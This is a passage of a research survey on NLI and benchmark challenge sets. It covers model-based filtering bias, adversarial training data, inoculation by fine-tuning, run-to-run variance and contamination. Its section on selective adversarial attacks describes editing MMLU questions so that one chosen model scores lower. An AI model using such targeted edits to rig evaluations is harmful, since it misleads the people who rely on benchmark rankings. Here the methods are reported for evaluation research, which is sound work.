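One response to these objections is to use several models, so that the set depends less on the faults of any one. How well this works depends on how much the models differ. ANLI's second and third rounds used groups of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points. This removed the guarantee of a zero score, but comparable RoBERTa models still scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds. Phang and colleagues suggest using a more varied group for AFLite, though they expect this would not fix its preference for disputed items.

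Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the effect of larger groups on two benchmarks outside NLI, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and BigCodeBench (programming tasks). Li's filters resemble the one used for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose builders removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

Under such a rule, one model's answer affects whether a question is kept only when the other models' answers leave it exactly at the threshold. The question is then kept only if the model gets it wrong. Taking part in the filtering therefore can't raise a model's score on the remaining questions, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. In Li's simulations on MMLU, taking part lowered a model's score by an average of 6.48 points in a group of 8 models and 1.03 points in a group of 64.

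Filtering can also put models related to the filter models at a disadvantage, even if they take no part in it. On BigCodeBench, Li compared filter groups in which four of the eight models came from one family with more varied groups. The family's other models scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, when the concentrated groups did the filtering. This effect is small, but the differences were much larger on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept. Half of MMLU-Pro's eight filter models were from the Llama 2 family. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed between the full question set and the kept questions, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. MMLU-Pro's builders also removed questions in a later review, so the filter may not be the only cause.

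When descendants of the filter models were excluded, rankings were stable among models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. Only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets of the same size. Most of the other changes involved models that scored close to guessing level. This supports the view that much of the instability in the filtered NLI sets arose because the scores were low and close together.

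### Better training data is a separate benefit

Another reply is that adversarial items are useful for training. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses for the same ten passages under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, and with a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, labelled as entailment or non-entailment. About 7,000 per group remained after other workers labelled them without seeing the writer's label.

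Researchers wrote a test set of about 1,000 items on the same passages without consulting a model. After the first four rounds, a model trained on the ordinary data did best on this test. By round 20, the model trained on data written against the regularly updated model reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People reached 93.2%.

The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and had fewer artifacts. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on those written against the updated model and 75.4% on the ordinary ones. Training on the adversarial data also helped ALBERT, which was not used to collect the data, but the benefit was smaller. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on the adversarial data and 83.1% after training on the ordinary data. The training and test items share the same ten passages, so the experiment does not show how large the benefit would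 be on new passages.

AFLite can also improve training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that AFLite kept, then tested it on the HANS items whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. It got 46.3% of the subsequence items right, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, and 38.5% of the constituent items, compared with 21.7%. Results on other tests were mixed.

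Items written or selected using a model's answers can be useful for training without being a fair test. Researchers judge training data by how the resulting model performs on something else, so it does no harm if the data over-represents one model's mistakes. A test set, however, has to measure every model in the same way. Wallace and colleagues could show the benefit of such training data convincingly because their test set did not depend on any model's answers.

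Missing skills are also less of a problem in training data than in a test set. The models in that experiment had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, where they could learn the easy cases. If a test set leaves out the easy cases, its score doesn't measure whether a model can handle them.

### Edits that harm one chosen model

Selection can also be used deliberately to make one model look bad. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited 285 MMLU questions with BAE, a word-replacement attack similar to BERT-Attack. Even the ordinary version of BAE, aimed at Qwen2-7B, lowered that model's accuracy by 22 points, compared with 8 for Mistral-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

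Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a constraint that favours edits that only the target model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of these experiments.

| Target model | Target, before → after | Other models, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59 → 46 | Qwen2-7B: 74 → 74; Llama-3.1-8B: 69 → 71 |
| Qwen2-7B | 74 → 58 | Qwen2-1.5B: 58 → 62 |

In the second experiment, the smaller Qwen model overtook the larger one. Its final lead of four points is only about 11 questions, but it had started 16 points behind. The search favoured versions that the other models answered correctly, so their gains don't mean that the edits made the questions clearer.

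The automatic similarity and grammar checks do not guarantee that the original labels were still correct after the edits, but the other models' correct answers are some evidence that they were. Even if every edit was valid, choosing different valid edits could change which model scores highest.

### Language models as the writers

A language model can do the crowd worker's job. Dubrovsky and colleagues trained one to paraphrase MMLU questions so that Qwen2.5-7B would answer them incorrectly. After three rounds of training, the paraphrases lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 71%.

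*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) automates a process much like ANLI's. A Llama 4 model writes a hypothesis given an SNLI premise, a label and one similar example for each label. The program discards the item if the target model, a small RoBERTa, labels it correctly. Three other language models then label the remaining items, and the program keeps only those to which all three assign the intended label. It then trains the target model on these items and repeats the process.

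*Learning What to Fail On* adds a step that selects errors worth training on. A program groups the surviving items by similarity, which might put negation errors in one group and number errors in another. A second program learns which groups to sample. Its reward rises when retraining improves the target model on validation data, and falls when the model gets worse at what it could already do or the extra data costs too much.

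The accuracy gains in the two papers are difficult to interpret. *Learning What to Fail On* reports the same main results as *VAULT* to two decimal places, although its method is different. Both also start from a RoBERTa score of 75.04% on ANLI, whereas Nie and colleagues measured 31.1% for a larger RoBERTa that had not been trained on ANLI. The papers are therefore better evidence of how to automate the process than of how well it works.

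If the surviving items were used as a test set, they would be biased against the target model and in favor of the three judges. The target model would score 0% on each new batch, because it got every item wrong. The judges would score 100% if they repeated their answers, because an item survives only when all three give the recorded label. Models related to the judges would probably have an advantage too.

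## Interpreting a low score

A model can score badly on a challenge set because its training data contained too few similar examples, because it cannot learn the skill even from suitable examples, or because the test is faulty. A low score alone is not enough to identify the cause. Adding similar examples to the training data can fix a shortage, but it won't help a model that cannot learn from them, and training on a faulty test only teaches the model to reproduce the test's faults.

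### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest giving the model a small dose of the challenge set, as a vaccine gives a patient a small dose of a pathogen. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on the original dataset, then test it on both the original and the challenge items. The challenge score is normally lower, which leaves a gap.
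2. Continue training on a small number of challenge items, at most 1,000, until accuracy on the original development data stops improving.
3. Test the model on both sets again, using challenge items it has not trained on.

Liu and colleagues tried this on ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both trained on MultiNLI, with five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests.

| Challenge score after retraining | Original score | Stress tests | Suggested cause |
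|---|---|---|---|
| Rises almost to the original score | Stays high | Word overlap, negation | The original training data lacked variety |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Spelling errors, length mismatch | The model has a more basic weakness |
| Rises | Falls | Numbers | The two datasets conflict in some way |

On the word overlap and negation tests, training on 100 items, equivalent to less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data, closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap. This suggests that the model could already classify the original sentences and failed only because it had not been trained on phrases like "and true is true".

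Even 1,000 items made little difference on spelling errors and length mismatch. ESIM had little room to improve on length mismatch, because its gap was only 2.5 points. The spelling result is more informative, since a version of ESIM that also took the individual letters of each word as input did not recover either. But misspellings vary far more than a fixed phrase does, so 1,000 items may be too few.

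The number test gave the oddest result. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 items and Decomposable Attention after 750, but both became much worse on MultiNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They found three rules that ignore the numbers:

| Where "more than" or "less than" occurs | Answer | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
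| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the premise | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

Together the rules label 82% of the test correctly. (In these counts the phrases are on the opposite side of the pair from where they are in Naik and colleagues' examples, so one of the two papers has the premise and hypothesis reversed, but the rules' accuracy is the same either way.) A model that learns such rules will do well on the number test but make new mistakes on ordinary items, where "more than" does not predict the label.

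### What retraining cannot show

Closing the gap doesn't prove that the model has learned the inference. Naik and colleagues' retrained model handled "and false is not true" but not "green is not red". In reading comprehension, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 400 passages with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. It closed more than 60% of its gap but got worse on ordinary passages, probably because it had learned to discount the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the risk that retraining fits a model to the artifacts of the challenge set. A stricter version of the method would train on some phrases or templates and test on others.

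Retraining also doesn't reliably expose wrong labels. If the errors are random, the model can't learn them, so its score stays low and it looks weak. If a rule produces the errors, the model can learn them and the gap closes. That may be part of what happened when RoBERTa-large trained on LIT's label-changing edits.

The method also needs a reasonable mix of labels. Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test, where every correct answer is "contradiction", because a model could master it by learning to give that one answer. The same doubt applies to Achard's retraining, because that test set also held only contradictions.

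A fall in accuracy on the original data is also hard to interpret. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that retraining RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited items about the contents of tables raised accuracy on the edited items and lowered it on the original ones. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a small language model trained on SNLI scored 29 to 33% on the three rounds of ANLI. Further training on ANLI raised these scores to between 45 and 58% but lowered accuracy on SNLI from 89.2% to 78.2%.

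Losses like these may mean that different answers score well on the two datasets. The model may also have forgotten what it learned from the original items once it stopped training on them. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI and ANLI together, scored 91.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 90.8% when trained without ANLI. That model was larger and the original dataset was different, but the result suggests that forgetting accounts for at least part of the loss on SNLI. Mixing original items into the extra training data would test this directly.

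### One hundred copies of one model

A low score can also result from chance differences in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and tested each copy on HANS. The copies all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training items and the random starting weights of the last layer, which chooses the label. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the HANS rows cover only items whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

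| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS: lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Lexical overlap: passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |

"The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". One copy of the model got every item of this kind wrong, while another got two thirds of them right. Their MultiNLI scores do not reflect this difference.

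More test items would not help. The lexical overlap row rests on 5,000 items, so the sampling error of each score is only about one point. The standard deviation between copies is 12 points. If two models both vary this much and a researcher trains each of them *n* times, the 95% margin for the difference between their averages is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 12^2}{n}}.$$

With one run of each model, the margin of error is 33 points. Five runs of each reduce it to 15 points, and reducing it to five points takes about 44 runs of each. A comparison based on one run of each model can therefore easily rank two models in the wrong order on this part of HANS.

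BERT's tendency to answer "entailment" when the words match persists across runs, although its strength varies. The single BERT model in the original HANS study scored 16% on the lexical overlap items, and another run might well have scored 40%. But all 100 copies failed on passives and scored at least 93% on each group of items whose hypothesis does follow.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the copies by their weights, putting two copies together if a path between their weights avoided any large rise in training error. The groups were essentially the same as those found by sorting the copies by their lexical overlap scores. Training seems to produce one of two distinct solutions, one that uses grammar and one that mostly matches words, and the two do equally well on MultiNLI.

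This problem also affects prompted language models, which receive instructions instead of training on the task. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, none of them instruction-tuned, on five NLI sets. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on all but one set. A single example improved their scores greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples.

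The choice of examples in the prompt also affects the score. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B had a macro-F1 (an average over the three labels) of 60.0 on round 3 of ANLI without examples. Its best scores with examples ranged from 62.9 to 66.8, depending on the length of the examples. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

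### Where current models stand

The next table separates classifiers trained on NLI data from prompted language models. Figures are accuracy in percent unless marked otherwise, and the dates are for the test results.

| Set | Trained classifiers | Prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT-base 52.4, RoBERTa-base 74.5 (2026) | GPT-4o 88 (2025); none found for 2026 |
| ANLI, average of three rounds | RoBERTa-large from 2019: 56.1 (November 2026) | Grok 4.7: 77.9; Qwen3.8-27B: 75.2; GPT-4o: 71.4 (November 2026) |
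| ANLI, round 3 only | RoBERTa-large from 2019: 45.5 (November 2026) | Best Llama or Mistral model: no more than 70 (2024); Gemma 3 27B: 66.8 macro-F1 (November 2026) |
| Stress tests | RoBERTa: 59 to 88 on the tautology tests (2020) | GPT-4o: 78 on a mixture (2025); none found for 2026 |
| AdvGLUE, MultiNLI items | DeBERTa: 53 to 58 (2021) | None found |

The 2026 HANS scores come from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and also tested ways to discourage shortcuts. The best one raised BERT's average by 12.6 points to 65.0%. This gain is almost three times the standard deviation between the improved model's runs, so it is probably real.

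The ANLI averages come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight language models. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and they tested it on the first 400 items of each task, which is too few to establish that it beats Qwen3.8-27B. The other five models scored between 51.4 and 63.6%. None of the results covers the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so 78% isn't necessarily the limit for current models.

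Developers have little reason to fill the gaps. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3's paper was the only one announcing a large language model that reported an NLI score. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and observed that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. On 27 of them, at least one model had scored above 80%. Only two of the other 25 dated from before 2023.

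Two recent studies of negation resemble the old stress test. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for several fairly small models on a controlled set of NLI items about negation. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 solved the set reliably, OLMo 3 and Granite solved only parts of it, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave nearly every item the same label. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and closed models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71% of cases, the models repeated the answer to the original question, here Madrid. These models failed to respond to a change of meaning, whereas the stress test measures whether a model can ignore a negation that doesn't change the meaning.

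### Low scores from doubtful labels

Language models lose some points on the older sets for answers that are not clearly wrong. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had apparently got wrong, and found room for interpretation in every one. In one item, the premise is that the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's best. The gold label is neutral, but 66 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators chose entailment, as Llama did. The same item is among the 526 that all 100 copies of BERT got wrong. Most people would have been marked wrong on it too, so the copies' agreement is not proof of a shared weakness.

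When Madaan and colleagues replaced the gold labels of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items with the new majority labels, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 64.0% to 69.7% and the 70B version's rose from 57.7% to 67.5%. Relabeling helped less on SNLI, where the 70B version lost two points.

Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on MultiNLI but 98.2% on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items, which are written in MultiNLI's style. The high score shows that Grok can do this kind of inference when the correct answer is clear. The new set contains only items on which every annotator chose the intended label, and annotators had to follow a strict rule that an entailed hypothesis "must be true". Both choices make the set easier, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how many of MultiNLI's labels are wrong.

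A preference for one label can also lower a model's accuracy. Muse Glimmer 30B scored 67.2% on MultiNLI and gave the same answer to 63% of the items, although each label is correct for about a third of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for such preferences by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, and their figures imply that this raises the model's accuracy to about 82%. The model's label scores therefore contained more information about the right answers than its raw accuracy suggests.

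Doubtful labels probably explain less of the loss on ANLI, where the linguist who tagged the development items rejected only 2 to 3% of them.

### Public items in training data

A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the test examples. All the sets in the table are public, and language models train on much of the public web.

Madaan and colleagues looked for test items in the training text of two Llama-style models, which they could search in full because they had trained the models themselves. They marked an item as exposed according to how much of it lay in runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also occurred in that text. They compared the score on the whole set with the score on the unexposed items. HANS had almost no overlap with the training text. SNLI and MultiNLI had a lot, but the two scores were almost the same. Nearly every ANLI item overlapped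 somewhere, which left too few unexposed items for a reliable comparison.

Most of the overlap probably comes from the premises. In the public training data of an OLMo model, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found text from about 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, and 21% of those in MultiNLI. They found only 1 to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Training on a premise alone helps a model much less than training on the whole item with its label.

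They also checked whether removing words hurt performance less on items with a known premise. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This is evidence that memorisation doesn't explain how models can still answer damaged items, but it doesn't show whether exposure raises scores on undamaged ones.

Both searches find only exact copies, so they would miss reformatted or paraphrased test items. Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models.

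### Replacing an exposed or solved set

An exposed set needs new items of the same difficulty. A solved set needs harder ones, and new items alone may not provide them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a way to measure the second problem. Their saturation index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

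SE is the standard error of the difference, calculated as if a set of *n* items had only $\sqrt n$ of them, so that very large sets don't dominate. The index is near 1 when the top models are too close to separate. For Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's eight language models, it is about 0.03 on ANLI and 0.79 on their new MultiNLI-style items, so ANLI still separates these models after six years and the new items hardly do.

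Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test items private made little difference, though only four of the 60 were private. Privacy helps prevent models from being trained on the test items, but models can still improve without having seen them.

Exposed items are easiest to replace when a program writes them. Old and new items from one template have the same form, so if a model scores lower on the new ones, that is good evidence that the model had memorised the old ones. Replacing items this way no longer works once models have learned the templates themselves, as BERT did when it trained on HANS items. Only new templates can then make the test hard again. Automatic variants such as MERGE's are just as quick to make, but they keep most of the seed item's text, so an exposed set should also get new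 seeds.

Language models have also made freely written items cheap. Access to hosted models for Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's entire study, including writing the new items, cost $126. The 14 volunteers who checked those items took a median of 21 seconds per item, and their labels matched the intended ones 85.6% of the time, so the human check was still necessary. At Kaushik and colleagues' prices, 1,000 revised items written and checked by people would cost about $1,100, which is affordable for a set that has to last a few years.

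Writing new examples to fool a current model is the most direct way to replace a set that models have solved, but it takes more work as models improve, as was already clear in ANLI's later rounds. Automatic attacks remove the need to write examples by hand, but people still have to check the labels.
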